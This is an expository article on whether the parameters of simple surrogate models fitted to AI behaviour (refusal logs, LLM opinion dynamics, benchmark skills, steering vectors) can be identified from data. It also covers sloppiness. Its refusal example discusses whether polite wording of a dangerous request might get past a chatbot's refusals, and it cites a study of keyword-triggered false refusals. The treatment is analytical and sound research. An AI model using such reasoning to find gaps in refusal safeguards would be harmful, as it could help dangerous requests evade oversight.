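# Identifiability of behavioural surrogate models fitted to AI systems

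## What is a behavioural surrogate, and when are its parameters identifiable?

A behavioural surrogate is a simple model that imitates the behaviour of a more complicated one. Researchers record what an AI system does on many inputs, choose a simpler mathematical form, such as a regression, a choice rule or a small neural network, and adjust its parameters until it reproduces the record. The AI system, called the target system, may be a chatbot, a population of language-model agents or a clinical risk predictor. The method uses only inputs and outputs, so researchers do not need access to the target system's internals.

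Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, used a simple version of the procedure. They invented 20,000 patients, each with up to 20 risk factors such as age, blood pressure and waist-hip ratio, and described each patient in words. They asked three large language models (LLMs), GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, ten times per patient for the patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Each LLM's surrogate was a linear regression of its answers on the risk factors.

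Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the target system's on a stated set of inputs. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, had OpenAI's LLM GPT-6 Astra write surrogates for 32 clinical models that it could only query. On test patients, these surrogates reached a mean R² of 0.976, where R² is the share of the variation in the target's output that the surrogate reproduces and 1 is a perfect match. This score does not depend on what later happened to the patients, and a faithful surrogate also reproduces the target's mistakes.

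The score depends on the choice of inputs. In an earlier experiment, *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra the raw weights of simulated clinical networks but no means of running them. In the failed attempts, GPT-6 Astra calculated the network's slope at a single midpoint patient, aged 60, and applied it to everyone. The slope was correct at the midpoint, but the resulting surrogate was poor over the whole set of test patients and included effects that the data-generating model did not contain.

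### Reading parameters and predicting behaviour

Many surrogates are meant to explain a system. In a second experiment, Han and colleagues asked the same LLMs to estimate kidney function from age, sex, blood creatinine and race. Doctors once applied a correction to such estimates for Black patients, which scientific consensus has since rejected. According to the fitted regressions, GPT-4's estimates were 15.3% higher for Black patients than for White patients of the same age, sex and creatinine level, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were 22.7% higher, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's were less than 1% higher. An audit has the narrower aim of finding where a model goes wrong. Liu and Yang planted one flaw in each of 24 models, such as understating the risk for a subgroup of patients. GPT-6 Astra listed suspected problems alongside its surrogate, and the list included the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs.

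Other researchers use surrogates to forecast behaviour or to replace the AI system with something cheaper to run. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, fitted a rule for how language-model agents change their opinions under pressure from their neighbours, and used it to forecast the opinions of whole communities from the agents' initial opinions. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, replaced every LLM household in a simulated economy with a twelve-parameter surrogate made up of one formula for whether the household works and another for how much it consumes. The LLM decisions used to fit the surrogate cost a few dollars, and the economy could then run at any size on a laptop. Han and colleagues found that their regressions ran 900 to 2,100 times faster than the LLMs they imitated.

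These purposes involve two different uses of a surrogate. A researcher may interpret a fitted parameter as a fact about the target system, as with the 15.3% above, or may use the parameters only to predict behaviour. Two parameter settings that produce the same outputs are equally good for prediction, but they may give conflicting accounts of the target, so a researcher who interprets the parameters cannot pick one arbitrarily.

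Han and colleagues argue that a surrogate must predict well before anyone interprets it, because a failed approximation doesn't explain the system's behaviour. This requirement is fair but not sufficient. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026), which describes an automated search for models of human choice, adds a separate requirement that a candidate model's parameters be identifiable. The search rejects candidates whose parameters correlate too strongly with one another.

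El and colleagues use a single fitted rule to forecast how communities will behave on new questions and on kinds of network absent from the fitting data. They also conclude from its parameters that friendly ties have more influence than unfriendly ones and that agents with the correct answer have the most influence. The forecasts support these conclusions only to the extent that no other parameter values would have produced equally good forecasts.

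Conversely, a stable coefficient can predict group behaviour poorly. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) placed LLM agents on a circle and measured how each responded to the positions of the others. When Claude agents received those positions as a numerical summary, the coefficient for moving towards the others was clearly positive and stable across the controlled inputs, which suggests that a population of them would gather in one place. In the experiment, the populations did not synchronise.

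### Fitting a surrogate

Fitting a surrogate means choosing the parameter values that make the recorded behaviour most probable. For any setting of its parameters, the surrogate assigns a probability to each output in the record. Suppose it gives a refusal the probability 0.9 for one prompt. That prompt contributes 0.9 if the chatbot refused and 0.1 if it complied. The product of these contributions is the likelihood of that setting, and the usual procedure searches for the setting with the greatest likelihood. When the outputs are numbers with normally distributed errors, this is equivalent to least squares. Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021) use this method in *On structural and practical identifiability*, an article on models of cell biology. They minimise the squared gaps between data and prediction, with each gap divided by its measurement error. Itkin calls fitting a surrogate to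 recorded decisions behavioural cloning.

A fitting routine returns one set of parameter values even when other sets would fit the data equally well. Smith, Vasishth and Engbert (2024), in *Investigating parameter identifiability and "sloppiness" in a dynamical model of reading*, warn that the fit can then be misleading even though the model's output looks reasonable.

### A chatbot that refuses some requests

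Suppose that a chatbot refuses some requests, and that its operator has a log of 1,000 prompts with the chatbot's decision on each. Every prompt carries two ratings: x1 for the danger of its subject and x2 for the hostility of its wording, both scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The operator fits the surrogate

P(refuse) = s(b0 + b1 x1 + b2 x2),

where s is the logistic function, s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The parameter b0 sets the chance of refusal for a prompt with average ratings. The parameter b1 expresses how strongly refusal rises with danger when the wording stays equally hostile, and b2 how strongly it rises with hostility when the subject stays equally dangerous.

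In this log the two ratings correlate at 0.98, because dangerous requests were nearly always hostile in tone and harmless ones were nearly always polite.

The danger surrogate gives b1 a large value and sets b2 to zero, while the hostility surrogate swaps these values. On almost every logged prompt the two ratings are close together, so the surrogates predict about the same chance of refusal and fit the log almost equally well. But they imply different explanations of the chatbot's behaviour, since the first attributes refusal to danger and the second to hostility.

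Suppose a user then politely asks how to culture a lethal pathogen. The danger surrogate predicts a likely refusal, while the hostility surrogate predicts that the chatbot will probably answer. Only prompts whose danger and hostility ratings differ can distinguish the two surrogates, and the log contains very few of them. How well these prompts distinguish the surrogates depends on how many there are and how strongly the ratings affect refusal.

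Refusals that depend on a request's wording also occur in real language models. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) studies false refusals, in which a language model turns down a safe request. In one experiment, it trained several variants of a model, each with a refusal statement tied to one keyword, such as "kill" or "steal". Each variant then complied less often with prompts containing its own keyword, while its compliance on the other keyword categories hardly changed.

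### When parameters are identifiable

Write θ for the full set of parameters, here b0, b1 and b2, and p(y | x, θ) for the probability that the surrogate gives to output y on input x. The parameters are identifiable if, for any two settings θ and θ′,

p(y | x, θ) = p(y | x, θ′) for every output y and every input x that the data could contain implies θ = θ′.

A model's parameters are identifiable if no two different settings of them give the same predictions on every input. Two different settings that do are observationally equivalent. Wieland and colleagues give the corresponding condition for differential-equation models and apply it to one parameter at a time, so some of a model's parameters may be identifiable while others are not.

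The refusal surrogate passes this test. If two parameter settings give the same chance of refusal on each of three prompts, and the prompts' pairs of ratings do not lie on one straight line, then the settings must have the same b0, b1 and b2. There are plenty of such prompts even when the two ratings have a correlation of 0.98. If the correlation were exactly 1, the two ratings would be equal on every prompt, and the predictions would depend on b1 and b2 only through their sum. The surrogate would then be structurally non-identifiable, because no number of further prompts of the same kind could show how to divide that sum between danger and hostility.

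Non-identifiability can occur in ordinary regressions. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, fitted a logistic regression to the refusals of 16 LLMs, using the LLM, task, prompt phrasing and persona named in the prompt as explanatory variables. Because every record comes from exactly one LLM, a model with an intercept and a coefficient for each LLM would make the same predictions if one added any constant to all 16 coefficients and subtracted it from the intercept. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues avoid this by making one category of each variable the reference. Their coefficient of −3.59 for Llama 3 8B therefore has meaning only as a comparison with Llama 2 13B. Villaverde and Banga (2017), in *Dynamical compensation and structural identifiability*, call estimates of the affected parameters meaningless when researchers do not correct the problem.

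In practical non-identifiability, the parameters could be separated in principle, but the available data leave at least one of them without useful bounds. The same refusal regression probably contains an example, the coefficient for Qwen2.5-32B, which never refused in any of the three tasks. When an LLM never refuses, lowering its coefficient always brings the predicted refusal rate closer to zero and slightly raises the likelihood, so the data bound the coefficient from above but not from below. The published value of −19.34 is presumably finite because Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues penalised large coefficients in the fit.

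Researchers disagree about where the practical failure begins. Wieland and colleagues count a parameter as identifiable once its confidence interval is finite, and note that earlier authors mostly had large intervals in mind. *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025) finds no universally accepted definition. The refusal surrogate falls in the disputed zone. With 1,000 prompts, b1 and b2 would normally each have a finite interval, but a wide one, and a higher estimate of b1 goes with a lower estimate of b2. An operator who needs to know whether good manners will get a dangerous request past the chatbot may find a finite interval no help at all. (Sloppiness, a very uneven sensitivity of the predictions to different combinations of parameters, is a related but separate condition.)

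Even if a model's parameters are provably identifiable, an experiment may not estimate them precisely. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) develops a model of choice under uncertainty, with parameters for beliefs and utilities, and applies it to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding choices that don't depend on beliefs makes the utility parameters identifiable in principle. But in simulations that kept the total number of choices the same, including such choices narrowed the uncertainty intervals for the utility parameters by less than 1%.

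Ambiguity can arise between different formulas as well as between parameter values within one formula. The surrogates that GPT-6 Astra wrote for Liu and Yang had a median of 128 terms, about 25 of them products of two inputs. A human analyst's surrogate for the same clinical models had 42 terms, only two of them products, and used smooth curves for the continuous inputs. Its mean R² was 0.959, not far below 0.976, but its coefficients cannot be matched one by one with those of the larger surrogates. For the chatbot, a rule that refuses whenever danger passes a threshold might fit about as well as the logistic formula, yet it has no b1 to compare. Showing that b1 is identifiable within the logistic formula does not exclude such alternatives. Statisticians call all the models in a class whose error is close to the best a Rashomon set.

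Misspecification is a separate problem, in which no parameter setting of the surrogate matches the target system. *BioPreDyn-bench* (2014), a collection of test problems for biological models, defines structural identifiability for noise-free observations and an error-free model structure, so a proof of it assumes that the model's form is correct. The data can determine a misspecified surrogate's parameters very precisely. In Han and colleagues' kidney experiment, the LLMs' answers clustered around particular values, whereas the regressions gave a smooth spread. Han and colleagues present the smoothness as an advantage, which it may be for a clinical tool, but it misdescribes the LLM, and no choice of coefficients removes that error. Their 95% interval for GPT-4's race multiplier runs only from 1.149 to 1.158. That interval measures how precisely 20,000 answers determine the best-fitting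 regression. It is not evidence that GPT-4 applies a constant multiplier, and neither would be the narrower interval obtained by adding another 20,000 answers.

### Inputs inside and outside the fitting data

An input is in-distribution for a surrogate if its kind is well represented in the fitting data, even if that exact input is not. It is out-of-distribution if its kind is rare or absent in those data. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests both situations when predicting LLM decisions. In one test, the case is new but the predictor has already been given decisions of the same sort. In another, the paper trains the predictor on two subject domains and tests it on a third.

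An input can be out-of-distribution even if each of its features is common in the log. The politely worded dangerous request has a common danger rating and a common hostility rating, but the combination is rare. The chatbot's developers may have trained it on thousands of polite requests for dangerous information, but such a request would still be out-of-distribution for the surrogate, which was fitted only to the operator's 1,000 prompts.

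Parameter values can also depend on the kind of input. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) reports a fitted coupling, which measures how strongly an LLM agent responds to a neighbour's opinion. When the neighbour gave a written argument instead of a bare number, the coupling rose from 0.18 to 0.35 for GPT-5.5 and fell from 0.43 to 0.27 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek would therefore appear more easily swayed than GPT-5.5 if the surrogates were fitted to bare numbers, but less easily swayed if they were fitted to written arguments.

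## Why can different parameter values predict exactly the same behaviour?

Different parameter values predict the same behaviour when a change in one parameter can exactly cancel a change in another. If the danger and hostility ratings in the refusal log were equal on every prompt, an operator could add 1 to b1 and subtract 1 from b2 without changing any predicted chance of refusal. A parameter change that leaves every prediction the same is called a symmetry, and a surrogate that has one is structurally non-identifiable.

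*Framing structural identifiability in terms of parameter symmetries* (2024) develops this idea for differential-equation models by studying a model's invariants, the quantities that no symmetry changes. In the refusal example, b0 and the sum b1 + b2 are invariants, but b1 and b2 individually are not. Data can determine the invariants but nothing else about the parameters.

### Sensitivity and utility in a choice rule

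Many surrogates for choices use the softmax rule, which gives option a the probability

P(a) = exp(β u_a) / Σ exp(β u_b),

where u_a is the utility of option a and the sum runs over all the options. The parameter β is the sensitivity. A system with a high β nearly always takes the option with the greatest utility, while a system with β = 0 chooses at random. With two options the rule becomes s(β(u_a − u_b)), where s is again the logistic function.

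Suppose a chatbot prefers one of two answers 73% of the time. A sensitivity of 2 and a utility difference of 0.5 predict this rate, and so do a sensitivity of 0.5 and a utility difference of 2. One account describes a slight preference that the chatbot follows consistently, and the other describes a strong preference that it follows erratically. Recording more choices can't settle the matter, because multiplying β by any positive number and dividing every utility by the same number leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Researchers therefore fix the scale by convention, for example by setting β to 1. A larger utility difference in one chatbot than in another may then reflect a higher sensitivity. (Reward functions have further symmetries, which complicate attempts to infer a system's goals from its choices.)

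The opinion model of El and colleagues contains the same redundancy. A sensitivity multiplies both the pressure from an agent's neighbours and the agent's own leaning on the question, and they absorb it into the fitted coefficients. They later reintroduce it as a temperature that divides the whole sum, with the fitted rule at temperature 1. A temperature of 2 with every coefficient doubled would give identical predictions, so the choice of 1 is a convention. Their finding that the communities lie below their critical temperature, at which the average opinion fluctuates most, does not depend on this choice. If the temperature and coefficients were both doubled, the critical temperature would double too, so the communities would still lie below it.

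### Three couplings and two kinds of neighbour

In these experiments, each agent holds an opinion of +1 or −1 and receives messages from friendly and unfriendly neighbours. Write F for the sum of the friendly neighbours' current opinions, U for the sum of the unfriendly neighbours' opinions, and g for the agent's own leaning. The fitted rule is

P(next opinion is +1) = s(B+ F − B− U + B0 (F + U) + g).

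The coupling B+ measures attraction to friendly neighbours, B− measures repulsion from unfriendly ones, and B0 measures the pull of any neighbour, whatever the tie. Collecting terms gives

P(next opinion is +1) = s((B0 + B+) F + (B0 − B−) U + g).

The predictions therefore depend on only two weights, B0 + B+ for a friendly neighbour and B0 − B− for an unfriendly one. Adding any number c to both B0 and B− while subtracting it from B+ changes neither weight.

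For example, the values (B0, B+, B−) = (0.4, 0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0.9, 0.1) both give a friendly weight of 0.9 and an unfriendly weight of −0.1. For an agent with F = 1, U = 2 and no leaning of its own, both settings make the sum inside the logistic function 0.7, which gives a 67% chance of a +1 opinion. But someone interpreting the parameters would report that attraction and repulsion are equally strong under the first setting and that attraction is nine times as strong as repulsion under the second.

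El and colleagues acknowledge that the three couplings are not jointly identifiable and that two would be enough, but they keep the third to make comparison with a simpler one-coupling rule easier. To pick one solution, they first estimate B0 in a rule that ignores whether ties are friendly, then hold it fixed while they estimate B+ and B−. As a check, they also fit all the couplings together with a small penalty on large values, and the identifiable combinations from the two approaches agree to two decimals.

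They argue that B+ and B− can be interpreted directly because the two-stage fit separates the effect of being a neighbour from the effect of the tie's sign. But this separation depends partly on the networks used for fitting. If most ties in those networks were friendly, the first stage would put B0 closer to the friendly weight. B+ would then be smaller and B− larger, even if the agents' responses to each kind of neighbour had not changed.

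The two weights do not have this problem. The table gives both weights for each language model, calculated from the published couplings. The objective questions are mathematics problems, and the subjective ones are political statements.

| Language model | Friendly, objective | Unfriendly, objective | Friendly, subjective | Unfriendly, subjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.03 | 0.18 | 3.00 | −0.47 |
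| Gemma-3n-E4B | 1.25 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.91 | 0.51 | 1.76 | −0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.94 | 0.36 | 2.34 | 0.32 |

El and colleagues claim that attraction outweighs repulsion, which would explain why communities tend towards consensus. They support this partly by noting that B+ exceeds B− in every fit, but that comparison is not identifiable. For GPT-4o-mini on objective questions they report B0 = 0.93, B+ = 2.10 and B− = 0.75, but B0 = 1.605 with B+ and B− both equal to 1.425 would predict exactly the same behaviour. They also cite the two weights, which do support the claim and suggest something stronger. An unfriendly neighbour has a clearly negative weight in only one of the eight fits, and in six of the others agents move slightly towards the opinions of neighbours they are supposed to disagree with.

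A similar check applies to El and colleagues' finding that agents with the correct answer have the most influence. They split B+ and B− according to whether the neighbour is currently right, which gives five couplings and four identifiable weights. Among friendly neighbours, the coupling for correct ones exceeds the coupling for incorrect ones by between 0.14 and 0.31. These gaps are identifiable because the symmetry shifts both couplings equally. El and colleagues add that incorrect unfriendly neighbours push harder than correct ones. That gap is also identifiable, but whether the influence is a push depends on the choice of B0. All the weights on unfriendly neighbours are positive in these fits, so agents follow an unfriendly neighbour less when it is wrong, but are not driven away from it.

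Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, reanalysed the same data with a rule that has one coefficient for F, one for U and no third coupling. This removes the redundancy from the formula, but Itkin notes that whether the remaining coefficients are identifiable still depends on the data.

### Redundancy that comes from the data

Itkin's rule also includes the numbers of friendly and unfriendly neighbours, n+ and n−, to separate the effect of having neighbours from the effect of their opinions. Together with the intercept b, these counts contribute b + a+ n+ + a− n− to the sum inside the logistic function. In Itkin's new experiments, the agents sat on a ring and each had exactly four neighbours. n+ and n− therefore always add up to 4, an exact dependence that statisticians call collinearity. As a result, adding c to both a+ and a− and subtracting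 4c from b doesn't change any prediction.

With b = 0, a+ = 0.3 and a− = 0.1, these terms contribute 1.0 for an agent with three friendly neighbours and one unfriendly neighbour. The values b = 0.4, a+ = 0.2 and a− = 0 also give 1.0, and the two settings give the same contribution as each other for every other agent on the ring. For an agent with only two neighbours, both friendly, they give 0.6 and 0.8. If the remaining terms are zero, the predicted chances of a +1 opinion are then 65% and 69%. Data that included agents with different numbers of neighbours would therefore remove this redundancy, but the redundancy among El and colleagues' three couplings would remain on any network.

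Collinearity in one part of a rule does not necessarily affect the rest. Itkin points out that the dependence among the intercept and the two counts does not by itself make the coefficients of F and U unidentifiable.

### Why regularisation does not settle the question

Fitting software often chooses among equally good sets of coefficients through regularisation, which adds a penalty for large coefficients to the measure of error. Itkin uses a ridge penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the intercept. Among sets that fit equally well, it selects the one that makes that sum smallest.

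In the ring example, the equally good settings have the form a+ = 0.3 + c, a− = 0.1 + c and b = −4c. The sum of the squares of a+ and a− is smallest at c = −0.2, which gives a+ = 0.1, a− = −0.1 and b = 0.8. On a ring where every agent has four neighbours, the penalty always makes the coefficients of the two counts equal and opposite, whatever the agents do. The fit is therefore not evidence that friendly neighbours encourage a +1 opinion and unfriendly neighbours discourage it to the same degree. For the agent with only two friendly neighbours, the penalised fit predicts a 73% chance of a +1 opinion, which differs from both earlier predictions.

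The penalised answer is reproducible, since anyone who repeats the fit on the same data will get it. Itkin distinguishes this from identifiability, which requires the observed behaviour itself to determine the coefficients. A penalty can help with prediction on similar data, but it is evidence about the parameters only if a researcher has independent reasons to expect small coefficients. The answer also depends on which penalty is chosen. A ridge penalty on the three couplings in the earlier example would select roughly (0.27, 0.63, 0.37), which gives a third account of attraction and repulsion with the same weights of 0.9 and −0.1.

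### Rotating the skills behind benchmark scores

Some surrogates contain quantities that nobody observes directly. A symmetry may then change these hidden quantities and the parameters together without changing the predicted behaviour. *Framing local structural identifiability and observability in terms of parameter-state symmetries* (2026) extends the theory of invariants to such cases.

*Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) fits a model of this kind to the scores of many LLMs on 12 benchmarks. The model assumes that a few hidden skills determine the scores, and that an LLM's skills depend on its number of parameters, the amount of text it was trained on and its model family. A table of loadings describes how much each benchmark draws on each skill. To predict an LLM's score on a benchmark, the model multiplies each skill by the benchmark's loading for that skill, adds the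 results and a constant, and converts the total into a score.

Suppose there are two skills and two benchmarks, and each benchmark draws on a different skill with a loading of 1. An LLM with skills of 2 and 1 gets totals of 2 and 1. Replacing the skills with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, gives the LLM new skills of about 2.12 and 0.71. If the loadings become 0.71 and 0.71 for the first benchmark, and 0.71 and −0.71 for the second, the totals are again 2 and 1. The original version describes two separate abilities, while the rotated version describes a general ability that helps on both benchmarks and another that helps on the first but hurts on the second.

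Maia Polo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this is the only kind of freedom in a basic version of their model. The curve that converts totals into scores and the score expected from guessing must be known in advance. The skills must average zero and have a fixed covariance, and neither the loadings nor the LLM characteristics may contain redundant columns. Any two solutions then differ only by an invertible matrix M that multiplies the loadings, with a compensating change to the skills. If the skills are also uncorrelated with equal variance, M can only rotate or reflect them. The proof does not cover the more flexible version, which learns the conversion curve from data.

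To choose among these solutions, they use Geomin, a standard method that looks for a rotation in which each benchmark depends on few skills. They then name the three skills "Reasoning", "Knowledge" and "Instruction Following", which they describe as a subjective choice. Predicted benchmark scores are the same under every rotation, but claims about a named skill depend on which rotation is chosen. For a training budget of about 3.3 × 10²² operations, they calculate that Reasoning is highest for a model with 31 billion parameters trained on 0.18 trillion tokens, and Knowledge for one with 0.37 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. A different rotation would mix the skills and could change both recommendations, although the best allocation for any particular benchmark would stay the same.

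Choosing the number of skills is a separate problem, because the number affects the predictions as well as the interpretation. Maia Polo and colleagues chose three skills because that version predicted best in one of their comparisons. They report that their interpretation of Instruction Following no longer holds with four skills, and that with two, Instruction Following gets mixed up with the others.

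### The rank test

Researchers can look for symmetries without guessing them. For a set of inputs, they calculate how much a slight change in each parameter changes each of the surrogate's predictions. The results form a matrix with one row per prediction and one column per parameter. Its rank is the size of the largest set of columns in which no column is a linear combination of the others.

If the rank equals the number of parameters, no small change of parameters leaves all the predictions the same. If the rank is lower throughout a neighbourhood of the fitted values, the number of independent redundant directions is

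number of parameters − rank.

In each row, the columns for the three couplings B0, B+ and B− contain F + U, F and −U, multiplied by a factor common to the row. The B0 column equals the B+ column minus the B− column, so the rank is at most 2 and at least one direction is redundant. It follows that raising B0 and B− and lowering B+ by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged. Because the parameters enter this logistic rule as a weighted sum, the rank test covers large parameter changes as well as small ones.

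In other models, the matrix can have full rank at a parameter value even though another value some distance away gives the same predictions. If predictions depend only on θ², then θ = 1 and θ = −1 give the same predictions, yet the matrix has full rank at both. Low rank at a single point does not prove that another value gives the same predictions, either. If predictions depend on θ³, their rate of change is zero at θ = 0, so the matrix has low rank there, but no other value gives the same predictions. Researchers can guard against this mistake by repeating the test at several parameter values.

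### Why more prompts of the same kind do not help

A new prompt adds rows to the matrix, but it raises the rank only if at least one of those rows is not a linear combination of the existing rows. A million more prompts with equal danger and hostility ratings would not change the rank, but one polite request for dangerous information would raise it.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) applies this reasoning to steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that researchers add to an LLM's internal activations to change its behaviour, for example to make its answers more formal. Steering vectors are not behavioural surrogates, because using them requires access to the LLM's internals, but researchers often judge them by their effect on outputs.

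For a small steering strength α, adding a vector v changes the LLM's output scores by approximately αJv, where J is the matrix of each score's sensitivity to each activation. If the rank of J is less than the number of activations d, then Jv0 = 0 for some nonzero vectors v0. These vectors lie in the null space of J, which has dimension d − rank(J). Since J(v + v0) = Jv, the vectors v and v + v0 have the same effect, and we cannot tell from the output scores which of them represents formality.

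The matrix J differs from prompt to prompt, so v0 must lie in the null space of J for every prompt in the data. Adding prompts with the same null space cannot separate v from v + v0, but adding a prompt for which Jv0 is not zero can. The proof assumes that all prompts share a single v0, but such a vector may not exist even if J has rank below d for each prompt.

The experimental evidence is weaker than the algebra. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated that activations in a Llama model with 4,096 dimensions effectively varied in only about 60 of them. The estimate used activations from 200 prompts. If each prompt gave one vector, this sample could not have shown more than 200 directions, and they acknowledge that they did not check the null space of J directly. They also added random vectors at right angles to v and compared the resulting text using automatic classifiers for traits such as formality.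 The average difference was 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for a Qwen model, both below 0.2, their threshold for a negligible effect.

For formality in Llama, steering moved the model's output scores by a distance of 119, and adding a perpendicular vector of matching size moved them by a further 64. The two interventions are therefore not observationally equivalent to a researcher who records output scores, even if a classifier rates the resulting text about the same. Venkatesh and Kurapath found that the classifier ratings did not generally diverge on prompts from other topics and genres. But for truthfulness and agreeableness, the ratings differed by about 0.7 standard deviations even on the original kind of prompt. They attribute this to noisy classifiers, but that is doubtful because the measure already divides by the spread of the classifiers' scores.

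## What is sloppiness, and how does it differ from non-identifiability?

A surrogate is sloppy when its predictions are much more sensitive to some combinations of parameters than to others. Slight changes in the sensitive combinations, called stiff directions, noticeably alter the predictions, while large changes in the others, called sloppy directions, can have almost no effect. Identifiability concerns whether the data can determine the parameters. Sloppiness and non-identifiability often occur together, and some researchers have treated them as the same thing, but a model can be both sloppy and identifiable, or neither.

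### The Fisher information matrix

The Fisher information matrix combines the sensitivities used in the rank test with the size of the measurement errors. Suppose that a surrogate's outputs are numbers with normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ. The matrix entry for the parameters θj and θk is then

F_jk = (1/σ²) Σ (∂f_i/∂θj)(∂f_i/∂θk),

where f_i is the prediction for input i and the sum runs over all the inputs. As *From Overparameterised Expressions to Parsimonious Models* (2026) explains, independent observations add up, so each new input contributes its own term. For other kinds of output, such as refusals, the entry is the average of the same product with log p(y | x, θ) in place of f_i/σ.

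Each eigenvector of this matrix is a direction in parameter space, and its eigenvalue λ measures how strongly the predictions change along that direction. Moving a distance δ from the best fit along the eigenvector lowers the log-likelihood by about λδ²/2, so λ is the curvature of the fit. Parameter settings that fit equally well form an ellipsoid around the best fit. Its axes lie along the eigenvectors and have lengths proportional to 1/√λ, so it is short in stiff directions, where λ is large, and long in sloppy ones, where λ is small.

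The eigenvalues also limit the precision of estimates. By the Cramér-Rao bound, no unbiased estimate along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ can have a variance below 1/λ, or a standard deviation below 1/√λ. With plenty of data, maximum-likelihood estimates come close to this limit. If λ is zero, the bound is infinite and the direction is redundant by the rank test.

### The eigenvalues of the refusal log

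In the refusal surrogate, each prompt contributes information equal to p(1 − p) times the products of its ratings, where p is the predicted chance of refusal. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.09 when p is 0.9, because a nearly certain outcome provides little information.

If the odds are close to even on most of the 1,000 prompts, the part of the matrix for b1 and b2 has 250 on the diagonal and 250 × 0.98 = 245 off it. The eigenvector that changes b1 and b2 by the same amount has eigenvalue 250 × 1.98 = 495. The other, which raises one slope and lowers the other equally, has eigenvalue 250 × 0.02 = 5. The standard deviations along these directions are 1/√495 = 0.045 and 1/√5 = 0.45.

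The log therefore determines the combined effect of danger and hostility ten times more precisely than how that effect is split between them. Each slope has a standard deviation of about 0.32, nearly all of it due to the sloppy direction. If the estimate of b1 were 0.5, its 95% interval would run from about −0.1 to 1.1, so the operator could not tell whether danger raises the chance of refusal when hostility stays the same.

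By the usual standard, this surrogate is not even sloppy, because its smallest eigenvalue is about a hundredth of its largest. *Sloppy models can be identifiable* (Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto, 2014) concludes from earlier work that a model counts as sloppy when its smallest eigenvalue is less than about a thousandth of its largest.

### The sloppy pattern

In a typical sloppy model, the eigenvalues are also spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so each is smaller than the one before by a similar factor. There is then no natural cutoff between the important and unimportant combinations of parameters.

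Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015), in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, illustrate the pattern with a sum of exponentials,

y(t) = Σ exp(−θk t).

This formula could describe a mixture of radioactive substances when a detector records only their total activity. If one substance decays a little more slowly and another a little faster, the total hardly changes. For example, rates of 1 and 1.2 give almost the same curve as two rates of 1.1. Both curves start at 2, and they never differ by more than 0.005. Raising both rates, from 1 and 1.2 to 1.1 and 1.3, changes the curve by up to 0.064.

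The spread appears with as few as three rates. For rates of 1, 2 and 4, with continuous measurement and constant noise, the eigenvalues for proportional changes in the rates are in the ratio 1 : 0.15 : 0.013. Each is roughly a tenth of the one before, and adding more rates widens the range.

In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007) looked for sloppiness in 17 published models of processes such as metabolism and the daily rhythms of cells. The models had from about ten to more than 200 parameters. All 17 were sloppy, and in all but one the eigenvalues spanned more than six orders of magnitude, so the longest axis of the ellipsoid was more than 1,000 times as long as the shortest. Few of the axes lined up with a single parameter, so in most of the models nearly every parameter was part of some sloppy combination.

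They then calculated how precisely ideal data would determine the parameters, assuming that each model was exactly right and that researchers had 100 measurements per parameter, each with a 10% error. In most of the models, many parameters were uncertain by more than 100%. Real data gave a similar result for a 48-parameter model of how cells respond to growth factors. After a fit to 68 data points, the 95% interval for every parameter spanned more than a factor of 50, but the model still made some precise predictions.

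### What does sloppiness imply?

Gutenkunst and colleagues concluded that modellers should focus on predictions rather than parameter values. This advice is still influential. *A kinetic mathematical model of comprehensive iron metabolism* (2025) cites it to defend a yeast cell model with many uncertain parameters.

Transtrum and colleagues make a much broader claim. They report sloppy models in fields from particle accelerator design to insect flight, and argue that sloppiness is the reason the world is comprehensible at all. On this view, simple theories work because most microscopic details lie in sloppy directions and have little effect on what people observe. The explanation is attractive, but it goes well beyond the evidence from the fitted models. Gutenkunst and colleagues used the word "universal" more carefully, to mean a common pattern with a common cause, and noted that not every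 model need share it. Large models of cells are sloppy, but a surrogate with a handful of parameters may not be, so researchers have to calculate the eigenvalues in each case.

Chis and colleagues disputed the inference that a sloppy model's parameters are unknowable. They examined six biochemical models, all sloppy by their standard, and found every one at least locally structurally identifiable, meaning that no other nearby parameter setting gives the same noise-free predictions. They present this as contradicting the earlier work, but the conflict is smaller than they suggest. Gutenkunst and colleagues had argued that ordinary fits often leave parameters poorly determined, and had acknowledged that experiments measuring each parameter separately would not produce sloppiness.

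Simulations by Chis and colleagues are a more serious challenge. One of their models describes a chain of 14 substances and has 16 parameters. With 56 measurements of only the first and last substances, the eigenvalues spanned about 20 orders of magnitude. When the same number of measurements covered all 14 substances, they spanned about six. Chis and colleagues also added simulated experiments chosen to improve the estimates. The model was still sloppy, but in one design the confidence intervals averaged 4.7% and the widest was 10.5%.

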